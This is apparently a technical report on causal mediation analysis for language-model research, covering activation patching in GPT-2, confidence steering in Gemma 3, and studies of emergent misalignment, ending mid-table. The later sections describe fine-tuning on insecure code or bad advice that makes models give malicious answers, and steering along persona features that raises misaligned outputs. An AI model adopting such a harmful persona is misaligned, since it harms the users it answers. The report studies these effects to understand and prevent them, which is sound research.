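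The true average of Y(1, M(0)) is now 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 90 = 30 percent. The average of Y(0, M(0)) is 12 percent, so the natural direct effect is 18 points. The formula still gives an average of 22 percent and an effect of 10 points, because it uses the average of 50 percent for fragile copies.

Suppose a researcher then runs a large experiment that randomizes the data and forces the persona on or off. The four averages are 10, 15, 20 and 50 percent whether or not fragile copies exist. After harmful training, nobody can tell which copies are fragile, because that depends on what sound data would have done to them. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, construct a similar example, in which an analyst holds a false belief about the natural direct effect that no experiment on the treatment, mediator and outcome could refute.

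Researchers disagree about how much this should worry us. The example is contrived, since fragility affects the persona only after sound data and the answers only after harmful data. Pearl's causal models rule out such cases by requiring that the noise terms for the mediator and the outcome be independent, so that nothing left off the graph affects both. On a stricter, Popperian view, a quantity that no experiment can check is not scientific. Robins and Richardson, who don't fully side with either view, suggest looking for a practical intervention that would block only the path in question, such as a version of the drug that doesn't cause headaches, because the natural direct effect then corresponds to something a trial could measure.

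The controlled direct effect avoids the problem. Robins and Greenland point out that researchers who randomize both the treatment and an intervention that blocks the mediator's effect can estimate how much of the harm they would prevent by controlling the mediator, even when the treatment and mediator interact. For many safety decisions, a developer needs only this estimate. In the first example, keeping the persona off prevents 35 of the 40 points.

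Language models also allow a solution that isn't available in medicine. A network can process the same input twice, so a researcher can record the mediator in one run and insert it into another. Activation patching is based on this idea.

### Confounders that the treatment causes

Cross-world independence also fails if the treatment changes a variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose training on harmful advice files gives a model a blunt style (L). Bluntness changes the persona reading and also makes a grader score the answers as less aligned.

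Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome for a copy that writes its answers as bluntly as harmful data make it, but has the persona reading it would have had if it had trained on sound data and stayed polite. To find this outcome, we would have to know how L(0) and L(1) are related in the same copy, but we can observe only one of them in each copy. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Zhou and Wodtke, 2025) notes that researchers cannot identify the natural effects through the persona in this situation without further assumptions, even if they measure L and control for it.

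Measuring L does help with the controlled direct effect, but entering it as an ordinary covariate is a mistake. Bluntness carries part of the direct effect, so holding it fixed removes that part. The correct formula averages over L separately for each kind of training data:

Σ_l E[Y | X = 1, m, l] P(l | X = 1) − Σ_l E[Y | X = 0, m, l] P(l | X = 0)

This lets harmful data change the model's style while the persona stays at m. It is a simple case of what Robins and Greenland call the G-computation algorithm.

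Researchers can also treat bluntness and persona as a single set of mediators. Zhou and Wodtke show that they can then estimate a joint natural indirect effect if the usual assumptions hold for the set. This effect includes everything that passes through either variable, so an engineer can't use it to work out how much the persona contributes on its own.

### Interventional effects as a fallback

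Interventional effects replace each copy's own M(0) or M(1) with a random draw from the values found across all copies, or across those with the same C. Let G(0) be a draw from the persona values that occur after sound data and G(1) a draw from those after harmful data. The definitions are then

interventional direct effect = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]
interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

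Cross-world independence is no longer necessary, because nobody needs to know what a particular copy's persona would have been under the other treatment. A researcher could run the experiment by training copies on each kind of data, recording their persona readings, and assigning those readings at random to a new group of copies. With observational data, the method still requires that nothing unmeasured confounds the persona and the answers, but it allows confounders caused by the treatment if the researcher has measured them.

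The drawback is that random draws break any link between how a copy's persona responds to the data and how its answers respond to the persona. Suppose that in half of the copies, harmful data turn the persona on but the answers don't depend on it. In the other half, harmful data leave the persona off, though forcing it on would raise misalignment from 10 to 50 percent. If there is also no direct effect, harmful data change no copy's answers, so the total effect and the natural indirect effect are both zero.

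After harmful training, half of the copies have the persona on. If a researcher assigns these readings to copies at random, a quarter of all copies are sensitive to the persona and receive an "on" reading. Their rate rises by 40 points, which raises the average across all copies by 10 points. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 10 points even though nothing is mediated in this population, and the interventional effects don't add up to the total effect. Drawing the readings separately within each half would fix this, but the researcher would need to know which half each copy belongs to.

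Interventional effects therefore describe a policy of reassigning the mediator, which may differ from how the treatment works. Natural and interventional effects are equal when the assumptions for natural effects hold and the draws use the same C.

### Confidence and abstention in Gemma 3 27B

A recent study of when language models decline to answer is a good test of these assumptions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, 500 factual questions, each with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They measured the model's confidence in each option as the probability it gave to that option's number as the next token, rescaled to match the model's accuracy more closely.

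To build a steering direction, they chose 50 questions from a separate set, all of which the model had answered correctly. On 25 of them, the model's confidence in the best answer far exceeded its confidence in abstaining, and on the other 25 the two were close. They subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first. They then steered the model at eight strengths, four toward high confidence and four toward low, and compared each steered result with the unsteered result for the same question.

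Averaged over layers 30 to 40, abstention fell from 66.5 percent at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0 percent at the strongest high-confidence setting. Without steering, the rate was about 28 percent. The model answered nearly three times as many questions at the high-confidence extreme as at the low-confidence one, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 percent.

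Kumaran and colleagues wanted to know whether steering changed the model's confidence or the rule it uses to turn confidence into a decision. They defined a mediator for each. Confidence redistribution (M₁) is the change in confidence in the best answer minus the change in confidence in abstaining. For the policy shift (M₂), they fitted two curves relating confidence in the best answer to the chance of abstaining, one with steering and one without. M₂ for each question is the gap between the curves at the model's confidence on that question.

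They then used the product-of-coefficients method, with a logistic regression for whether the model abstained. The estimates are changes in the log-odds of abstaining per unit of steering toward high confidence.

| Pathway | Estimate | Reported share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence redistribution | 0.11 × (−5.15) ≈ −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Policy shift | −0.0038 × 56.6 ≈ −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Direct effect | −0.32 | not given |
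| Total | −0.82 | |

The three pathways sum to −1.09, a third more than the total. Computed the same way, the direct effect's share is 39 percent, and the shares add up to 132 percent. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the logistic scale and say that the relative contributions are still interpretable. They are harder to interpret than this suggests, because the percentages divide numbers on different scales. The total comes from a regression without the mediators, while the parts come partly from one with them. Logistic coefficients tend to grow when an analyst adds strong predictors, for the same reason that the odds ratio moved in the example of mild and provocative prompts.

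The model also includes no interaction terms between steering and the mediators, or between the mediators. Stata's manual shows that with two parallel mediators and all interactions, there are eight potential-outcome averages and six ways to split the total effect. The published split gives a single set of figures, which would be right if the interactions were negligible.

### Which assumptions hold

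The experimenters set the steering strength and applied every strength to every question, so nothing about a question could influence how much steering it received. The 59.5-point swing in abstention is therefore the total effect of steering.

Kumaran and colleagues only observed the mediators. They state two assumptions. The first, that nothing unmeasured confounds steering and abstention, is true by design. The second is that steering changes confidence before confidence changes abstention. They don't list a third assumption, that nothing unmeasured affects both confidence and abstention, although the split between direct and indirect effects depends on it most.

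They did test one possible confounder, question difficulty, because easier questions might respond more strongly to steering and also lead to fewer abstentions. Confidence redistribution accounted for 71.0 percent of the total when they controlled for difficulty using GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs, and 70.5 percent when they used Gemma's own accuracy. Comparing each question with itself also removes stable differences between questions.

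Neither check deals with confounders that steering causes. The steering direction came from questions that differed both in confidence in the best answer (averages of 0.64 and 0.29) and in confidence in abstaining (0.12 and 0.27). It may therefore represent a general readiness to answer as well as a sense of knowing the answer. If steering raises this readiness in later layers, the readiness could both increase the probabilities of the real answers and reduce abstention. The natural effects through confidence would then be unidentifiable, even if researchers could measure readiness.

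### A mediator that is almost the outcome

M₁ has a more basic problem. Gemma chose its answers by greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable token, so it abstained when option 5 was more probable than every real answer. M₁ measures the change in this same gap between option 5 and the most probable real answer.

Suppose that without steering, the model's confidence in its best answer exceeds its confidence in abstaining by 0.10. If steering changes this gap by −0.15, the new gap is −0.05 and the model abstains. The unsteered gap and M₁ together determine the choice, so a sufficiently flexible analysis that included both would find no direct effect of steering, whatever steering had done inside the network.

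A greedy model abstains whenever option 5, the abstain option, is the most probable. Confidence in that option is therefore closer to a second measurement of the outcome than to a mediator. This also makes the residual direct effect of −0.32 hard to interpret. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that it reflects nonlinear interactions or changes in confidence during the decision, but it could also arise because their regression omits the unsteered gap.

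Their results for GPT-4o in another experiment point to the same concern. They told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold. In the analysis that used confidence in the best answer measured with the abstain option present, abstention correlated with confidence at −0.91 and with the threshold at only 0.11. In the analysis that used confidence measured without the option, the correlations were −0.69 and 0.63. They call confidence measured with the option present "post-decisional" because it already reflects the decision. M₁ also comes from a prompt with the abstain option.

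Counting the policy shift as a second indirect effect mostly relabels a direct effect, because a change in abstention at a fixed level of confidence is what a controlled direct effect measures when confidence is the mediator. M₂ is also partly a summary of the outcome, because the curves behind it come from the model's abstentions. Those curves use only confidence in the best answer, so steering that moved probability from option 5 to the second-best answer would count as a change of policy.

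The mediation percentages therefore add little to the evidence from steering. A better mediator would be the steered model's confidence in its best answer when the prompt offers no way to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues used such a prompt, but only without steering. For each 0.1 increase in confidence on this prompt, GPT-4o was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain when it later saw the same question with the option to do so. This confidence could not include the decision to abstain, and it predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. But they measured this confidence without manipulating it, so some property of the questions could still have affected both confidence and abstention.

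## Activation patching as a measure of indirect effects

Activation patching is possible because a language model, unlike a patient, can process the same input again. A researcher records a component's output on one prompt (x′), inserts it while the model processes another (x), and measures the result. This gives Y(x, M(x′)) for an individual case instead of an estimate of its average in a population.

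In most patching studies, the treatment X is the prompt, the mediator M is the output of one component, and the outcome Y is a number computed from the model's output. The weights stay the same.

Patching makes the assumption of cross-world independence unnecessary because the researcher runs both prompts and observes both M(0) and M(1). This was impossible in the example of the "fragile" copies, where no experiment could reveal what a copy's persona would have been under the other kind of data. In patching, the researcher also sets M, so nothing can confound it with Y.

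Patching works even when the treatment causes the confounder, as with the blunt style that changed both the persona reading and the grader's scores. For a component in a late layer, everything that earlier layers compute is such a confounder. During patching, the earlier layers keep their values for the current prompt while the component gets its value from the other prompt, as the definition requires.

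### Four runs of the same model

A common test case is indirect object identification. The clean prompt (X = 1) is "After Anna and Tom arrived at the park, Tom handed a ball to", which a model should continue with "Anna". The corrupted prompt (X = 0) has the same wording but three unrelated names, such as Lucy, Mark and Paul, so no name occurs twice. The outcome is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Anna" minus its raw score for "Tom".

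To measure the role of one component, a researcher runs the model four times:

1. Run the corrupted prompt. Save the component's output, M(0), and the outcome, Y(0, M(0)).
2. Run the clean prompt. Save M(1) and Y(1, M(1)).
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace the component's output with M(0). Later components recompute their own outputs from what they now receive. The outcome is Y(1, M(0)).
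4. Run the corrupted prompt again with M(1) inserted. The outcome is Y(0, M(1)).

Researchers call the third run noising, because it damages a working run, and the fourth denoising, because it repairs a broken one. Their effects are

noising: Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) = natural indirect effect
denoising: Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = pure indirect effect

The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, gives the usual interpretation that noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Their results can disagree completely. Suppose heads A and B are both active on the clean prompt and inactive on the corrupted one, and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

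| The model answers correctly if | Noising A | Denoising A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B is active | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A and B are both active | 1 | 0 | +1 |

If either head alone is enough, noising A has no effect because B still supplies the answer. If both heads are required, denoising A has no effect because B is still inactive. A researcher who ran only one of the two tests would miss A's role in one of these cases.

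Real models show such gaps. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that noising the two most important attention layers disrupted the behavior much more than denoising them restored it, and it describes the layers as "more necessary than sufficient". They resemble the second row of the table.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) measured these effects in a language model, GPT-2, to study gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect for this sentence is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

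They then looked for the components that carry the effect. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word but kept a component at its original value. To measure the indirect effect, they kept the original sentence but gave the component the value it would have had with the changed word. They followed Pearl in calling this the natural indirect effect. This report calls it the pure indirect effect, and denoising measures it.

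To test attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, researchers used sentences in which "she" or "he" could refer to either of two people. They changed the pronoun and patched each head's attention from the pronoun to the other words. The smallest standard version of GPT-2 has 144 heads, and patching 10 matched the effect of patching all 144.

The direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect, which Vig and colleagues found surprising in such a nonlinear model. This sum leaves out the interaction, so it matches the total only if the noising and denoising effects are about equal. They checked this by comparing the two effects for every head and sentence. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and an R² of 0.78, so the effects agree well on average but less well in individual cases.

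Neurons behaved very differently, as the indirect effects of single neurons in the small model summed to 4.0, but patching all neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons act synergistically. However, some of this gap may come from the scale used to measure effects. If ten neurons each raise the ratio by 60 percent, their separate effects sum to 6, but together they multiply the ratio by 1.6¹⁰, an effect of about 109. On a logarithmic scale, the effects of these neurons would add, with no interaction.

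In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) credit this study with popularizing the use of indirect effects to find components. They organize the field by the kind of mediator researchers choose, from whole layers to heads, neurons and directions. Their formula for the indirect effect keeps the prompt fixed and changes the component, so it describes noising if the prompt is clean and denoising if it is corrupted. Two researchers who both report "the indirect effect" may therefore have measured different quantities.

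### Why the two effects differ

The *Curse of Multiple Mediators* paper, whose naming convention for indirect effects the previous section adopted, is mainly about this difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that noising measures more than a component's own contribution:

natural indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

The interaction depends on what the rest of the network is doing. It is hard to avoid in a transformer, the standard design for language models, because each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, from which later components take their input. A head contributes only one term to this sum, and the other heads in its layer and everything from earlier layers contribute the rest. The prompt can therefore always influence the answer by a route around the head, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the bypass.

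Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream at this point into the outcome, and let z be the stream's value on the corrupted prompt. Switching to the clean prompt changes the head's contribution by δ_M and the bypass by δ_B. The four runs evaluate Ψ at the four corners of a parallelogram, and the interaction is

Ψ(z + δ_M + δ_B) − Ψ(z + δ_M) − Ψ(z + δ_B) + Ψ(z) = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. It measures how much Ψ curves. In one dimension, for example, if Ψ(z) = z², z = 0, δ_M = 1 and δ_B = 2, the left side is 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4. The second derivative of z² is 2, so the right side is 1 × 2 × 2 = 4.

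The formula also limits how large the interaction can be:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (greatest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

The interaction is zero if changing the prompt doesn't affect the head, if it doesn't affect the bypass, or if Ψ is linear between the corners. It can be large if the two prompts produce very different activations. Vig and colleagues found little interaction among attention heads, perhaps because they changed only one pronoun and the total effect in the small model was a 25 percent change in the ratio.

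A researcher could eliminate the bypass by patching the entire residual stream at once, but the indirect effect would then equal the total effect by definition, and the researcher could no longer tell which component matters.

In experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the rank correlation between the noising and denoising measures ranged from 0.996, where the two rank components almost identically, to 0.10, where their rankings are almost unrelated.

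### An important head that looks minor

Their main case study is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Researchers had already worked out by hand how 26 of the model's attention heads perform this task (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2023). Roughly, some early heads detect that a name occurs twice, S-Inhibition heads use this information to steer attention away from the repeated name, and three Name Mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Two Negative Name Mover heads push the output toward the wrong name.

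Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. The table shows average effects on the logit difference for five heads. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Natural indirect effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by natural effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
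| L9H6 | Name Mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L5H5 | Detects repetition | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Inserting L9H9's clean output into a corrupted run (denoising) raises the logit difference more than inserting the output of any other head. But removing that output from a clean run (noising) lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, about a ninth of that increase. L9H6 ranks second by denoising, but noising it slightly improves the model's performance on the task, so a researcher who used only noising would list it among the most harmful heads.

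Denoising fails for different heads, such as L5H5, which helps the model detect the repeated name. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so later heads cannot use the information that denoising inserts, and L5H5's pure indirect effect is close to zero. But in the clean run, the rest of the mechanism depends on L5H5, and removing its output has an effect of 1.082.

Groups of heads can interact just as strongly. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all the heads outside the published circuit, the logit difference fell by 1.44, so these heads seem to help. But when the circuit's 26 heads were already patched, patching the others too raised the logit difference by 1.08. On 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, patching every head in the model lowered the logit difference less than patching only the circuit.

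### What makes up for a missing head

In the earlier sections, a real effect disappeared because an analyst controlled for a mediator or a collider. Here, L9H9's contribution nearly disappears even though the experiment has no covariates and no confounding. The figure of 0.294 correctly measures how much performance the model loses when this one head receives the wrong input and everything else works normally. It would be a mistake to read it as the head's contribution in the intact model.

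The usual explanation is that other components take over. The 2024 preprint of the Mueller survey notes that removing an attention head can cause others to compensate. It relates this to preemption, a term from the philosophy of causation for cases where a second cause would have produced the effect if the first had failed. The 2023 circuit study found eight "backup" heads that became important after the researchers disabled the Name Movers.

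Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this explanation by noising all three Name Movers and then measuring the other heads again. Some backup heads responded. The effect of L10H2 grew from +0.05 to +0.31, and L11H2 switched from harming performance (−0.36) to improving it (+0.24). But three of the four backup heads that behave most like Name Movers barely changed. These three have negative interactions of their own, which might have suggested that they were backups for the Name Movers.

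When the Name Movers were disabled, the effect of the Negative Name Mover L10H7 went from −1.25 to +0.27. That shift of 1.52 is larger than the combined shift of the eight backup heads, about 1.06. Much of the apparent compensation therefore comes from a head that normally counteracts the Name Movers and stops doing so when they are disabled. This is more like the earlier example of computing power and agreement, in which two pathways with opposite effects masked each other, than like a backup component taking over.

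Redundancy can hide components in other circuits too. In GPT-2's circuit for comparing years, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of MLPs (the other main kind of component in each layer) with their averages over a set of corrupted prompts. Replacing the output of one early MLP lowered performance by 0.374, and replacing that of the next lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, so scoring the two MLPs one at a time would underestimate their combined contribution.

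### Whether to report the interaction or remove it

One could try to avoid the problem by ranking components only by their pure indirect effects. This brings L9H9 back to the top, but only one of the nine heads that detect the repeated name stays in the top 26, whereas noising puts all nine in the top 26. One could also choose a corrupted prompt that produces little interaction. With symmetric token replacement, which swaps key words for similar ones, the interaction nearly vanished and the two rankings almost matched, but noising then missed four of the heads that detect repetition, including L5H5.

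Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the interaction as a separate result. This advice is practical because anyone who has measured noising already has three of the four runs needed to calculate the interaction. A large interaction means that the component's importance depends on the rest of the network, and the sign shows which of the two tests underestimates that importance.

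The interaction is less useful for explaining why. L5H5 helps the model and the Negative Name Movers hurt it, but both have positive interactions. The three unresponsive backup heads have negative interactions even though they don't back up the Name Movers. To find out which components depend on each other, researchers have to patch them together. The 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, which is manageable, but larger groups soon become too numerous to test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the interaction doesn't remove the need for such searches. Their test case was also unusually favorable because earlier researchers had already worked out what each group of heads does. It is still unclear how much interactions reveal about circuits that nobody has mapped.

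One of the two effects may be enough for a practical decision. A developer who plans to disable a head needs the noising effect, which shows what happens when the rest of the model works normally. Denoising tests whether a head's output alone can produce a behavior.

### Dependence on the prompt pair

Patching can only detect components whose output differs between the two prompts. Suppose the model cannot answer without a head that detects when someone is handing something over. If both prompts describe a handover, the head's output is the same in both runs, so patching it has no effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) formalizes this for an idealized model, where the effect of patching a component depends on how much its activation differs between the prompts, while the effect of deleting it depends on its whole activation. Without further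 assumptions, neither effect limits the size of the other.

Mueller and colleagues describe a trade-off between precision and coverage. Patching with a pair like "The key" and "The keys" isolates components sensitive to grammatical number, but it misses others that the task needs. Deleting components finds more of those, but it also picks out irrelevant ones. For example, deleting a neuron that detects the word "dog" might make a model worse at choosing between "is" and "are" after "dog", even though the neuron has no general role in grammar.

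Even when the corruption method stays the same, results vary between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the GPT-2 circuit, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across prompt pairs was larger than its average. The averages in the table are precise because they come from 1,000 pairs, but they poorly predict the effect for any single prompt.

### Activations that no prompt produces

Researchers often replace a component's output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. Mueller and colleagues point out that zero has no special meaning for a neuron and may lie far outside its normal range, so the model's response may reflect the strange input more than the loss of information. An average can have the same problem, and it also leaves the pure indirect effect undefined, because there is no corrupted prompt on which to run the model.

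Using a real activation from another prompt is better, but the combination can still be unnatural. When L9H9's output comes from the clean prompt and everything else comes from a corrupted one, the network may be in a state that no ordinary text would produce. The pure indirect effect correctly measures what happens in that state, but it may not help explain the network's normal behavior.

Researchers also combine patching results into descriptions of whole circuits, which assumes that a head's effect stays about the same when other heads change. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one head at a time generally cannot test this assumption. If head A feeds into head B, patching A lets B recompute, and patching B leaves A unchanged. Neither run shows what happens when the researcher changes A and also controls B.

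They therefore set both heads at once and computed the same kind of four-way contrast as the interaction above, with a second head in place of the prompt. For pairs of S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads in GPT-2, changing the first head altered the second's effect by a median of 2.62 percent of that effect's typical size. In a typical run, the largest deviation was 17.4 percent. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small deviations, but a planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too close to numerical noise.

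This is consistent with the large interaction for L9H9, because a head's effect can depend very little on any one other head and still depend heavily on all of them together. Kadu and colleagues changed one upstream head, whereas noising and denoising differ in everything that reaches the output through the bypass.

### Effects of inputs and effects of training

Patching usually explains why a finished model responds differently to two prompts, but the analyst with 40 fine-tuned copies wants to know why two kinds of training produce different models. Vig and colleagues offer some evidence about training. Replacing professions with gendered words such as "man" had an average total effect of 0.12 in a GPT-2 with random weights, compared with 112 in the trained model. Training therefore created the bias, but this comparison cannot show which training examples did so.

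Finding where a trained model processes something also doesn't reliably show where to edit the model to change it. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which the components that patching identified were not always the best ones to edit.

Researchers could apply patching to the persona question by training one copy of a base model on harmful advice and another on sound advice, then giving both the same prompt. They would record the persona activation in the sound-advice copy and insert it into the harmful-advice copy. If training has not changed what the persona direction represents, the patched copy's output is Y(1, M(0)) for these two copies, with the training data as the treatment. But the harmful data changed all the other weights while the persona was free to shift. If researchers had held the persona in place from the first training step, those weights might have changed differently,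 and the finished model could give different answers.

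## Fine-tuning studies: holding an internal feature fixed during training

Researchers have to intervene during training to find out how a model develops when its persona is held fixed. Some studies of emergent misalignment have done this, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

### The effect and the proposed mediator

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf gives the rate of malicious answers as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a broader set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

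However, Nadaf cites a replication attempt that found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. In Nadaf's own runs on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, training on the security-course version produced slightly more misaligned answers (4.5 to 8.0 percent) than training on the plain insecure code (1.8 to 5.2 percent).

According to the persona hypothesis, a model learns to represent different kinds of characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes a harmful character more active, and the model then answers questions on every topic as that character would. Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, and the models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. On this account, the persona shift M is a mediator between the training data X and the misaligned answers Y.

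Fine-tuning might instead change weights that serve many purposes, making behavior worse in several areas at once. The persona could still shift, but as a side effect. Under both accounts, X, M and Y would correlate.

### Correlations with the persona shift

Much of the correlational evidence uses persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues (2025) compute by subtracting a model's average activations on answers without a trait from its average on answers with the trait. Nadaf reports that shifts along these vectors predict how a model's behavior changes after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to monitor models, but the correlations they found came mostly from differences between prompt types and shrank when they controlled for prompt type. That control is appropriate because the prompt can confound the effect of M on Y.

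*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code. One was ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. The others used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additions to them. The rank of these additions limits how complex a change they can make. The table compares the direction of each model's average change in activations with the persona direction. Each result comes from a single run.

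| Training method | Cosine with persona direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | 1.3% |
| All weights | −0.10 | 0.1% |

The correlation between the last two columns is about 0.88, but across only four models. The training method could also affect the answers without involving the persona. For instance, the rank-64 models fitted their training data more closely than the rank-1 models did.

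The persona measurement is also flawed because Drake and Eberstadt computed the direction by comparing misaligned and aligned answers to the questions they used for testing, so their M is partly built from Y. When they measured the shifts on answers to different questions, all the models in the table moved away from the persona, although full fine-tuning still produced the largest shift. In one of five repetitions at rank 32, the model trained on insecure code moved further toward the persona than one trained on secure code, yet both gave misaligned answers only 0.12 percent of the time. A measurable persona shift is therefore not always enough to produce misalignment.

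If the cases are questions instead of models, the question itself can be a confounder. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that activations on the test questions before any harmful fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variance in how aligned the answers to each question were afterward. A question that evokes a darker character from the start could have both a high persona reading and bad answers after training, even if training had not changed the persona.

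Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment mostly increased as models fitted their harmful training data more closely. How much a model has learned may therefore affect both its persona and its answers. An analyst who controls for the persona shift might find that the partial correlation between harmful data and misalignment is zero. Full mediation would produce this result, but so would the situation in the earlier example, where an unrecorded number of training steps made an inert persona seem to mediate the whole effect.

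There may also be too little overlap to estimate a partial correlation. Wang and colleagues could separate the aligned models they studied from the misaligned ones by how much the toxic persona feature increased, even on a single prompt. Comparing models with the same feature value may therefore violate the positivity requirement.

### Steering a finished model

Steering gives much better evidence that the persona affects the answers. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activation rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered GPT-4o along each one. They kept the ten that most strongly raised misalignment when added to the original model and lowered it when subtracted from the fine-tuned models.

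*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* repeats this approach with four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering along a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62 percent of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on harmful advice made at most 35 percent misaligned in any of the four models. That feature had by far the strongest effect among roughly 30 candidates per model, and only a fifth of the candidates produced any misalignment.

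The paper's random control is informative because it uses features that fine-tuning had also shifted. For three of the models, the highest rate that a random feature from the 200 most shifted could produce averaged 0.06 to 0.20 percent, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the candidates chosen by meaning. Among the candidates, the size of the shift did not predict the effect of steering. A feature can therefore respond strongly to the training data but have almost no influence on the answers, so a large shift is not enough to make it a mediator.

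Steering a model that hasn't been fine-tuned tests only the step from M to Y. It cannot show that training on harmful data shifts the persona, or shifts it enough to affect Y. Nadaf's injection experiment, described earlier, shows how much the size of the shift matters. Its doses are percentages of the activation vector's typical length.

| Injected dose | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% |
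| 15% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 5.6% |
| 25% | 19.8% |
| 30% | 45.4% |

A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at any of these doses. Fine-tuning on bad advice produced misaligned answers 27.7 percent of the time. If this training shifted the persona as far as the 15 percent dose does, the shift alone would explain almost none of the misalignment, whereas a shift equal to the 30 percent dose would more than explain it. To estimate the pure indirect effect, a researcher would have to measure the shift that training produces and inject the same amount. The 62 percent for Gemma likewise measures the feature's effect at the best steering strength, not its effect during fine-tuning.

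Removing the persona from an already misaligned model comes closer to testing mediation, because the harmful training has taken place. Nadaf deleted the persona directions from a published misaligned model as it answered, and its misalignment rate fell from 27.9 to 17.7 percent. Deleting random directions left the rate at 28.2 percent. Drake and Eberstadt also deleted the persona from a model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, and the rate fell from 21.4 to 9.8 percent. Deleting a random direction again changed the rate little.

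They also built a second persona vector by Chen and colleagues' method, without using any misaligned fine-tuned model. Adding this vector caused misalignment in all three models they tried, but deleting it from the medical model did not help. *Data Attribution* similarly reports that the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to reverse it across all kinds of harmful data. So a fine-tuned model does not necessarily rely on a direction that can cause misalignment.

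Subtracting a feature gives weaker evidence than deleting it, because strong negative steering pushes the persona below its normal level. This could offset damage that reached the answers by another route.

### Removing the persona throughout training

Nadaf defined the persona directions before fine-tuning. The model first wrote answers under a neutral prompt. It then read each answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same writer as cautious. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflected what the model had been told about the writer. Nadaf kept up to four such directions at each of three layers.

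During fine-tuning on risky financial advice, Nadaf then applied a projection at these layers every time the model processed an example:

h ← h − QQᵀh

Here h is the list of activations and the columns of Q are the persona directions. The operation sets the component of h along each direction to zero and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Nadaf switched the operation off before testing the model.

The table also includes runs in which Nadaf filtered the weight updates instead of the activations. Narrow adherence is the share of answers on the training topic that resemble the training data, which is bad advice in every row except the benign one.

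| Training data | Intervention during training | Misaligned answers | Narrow adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
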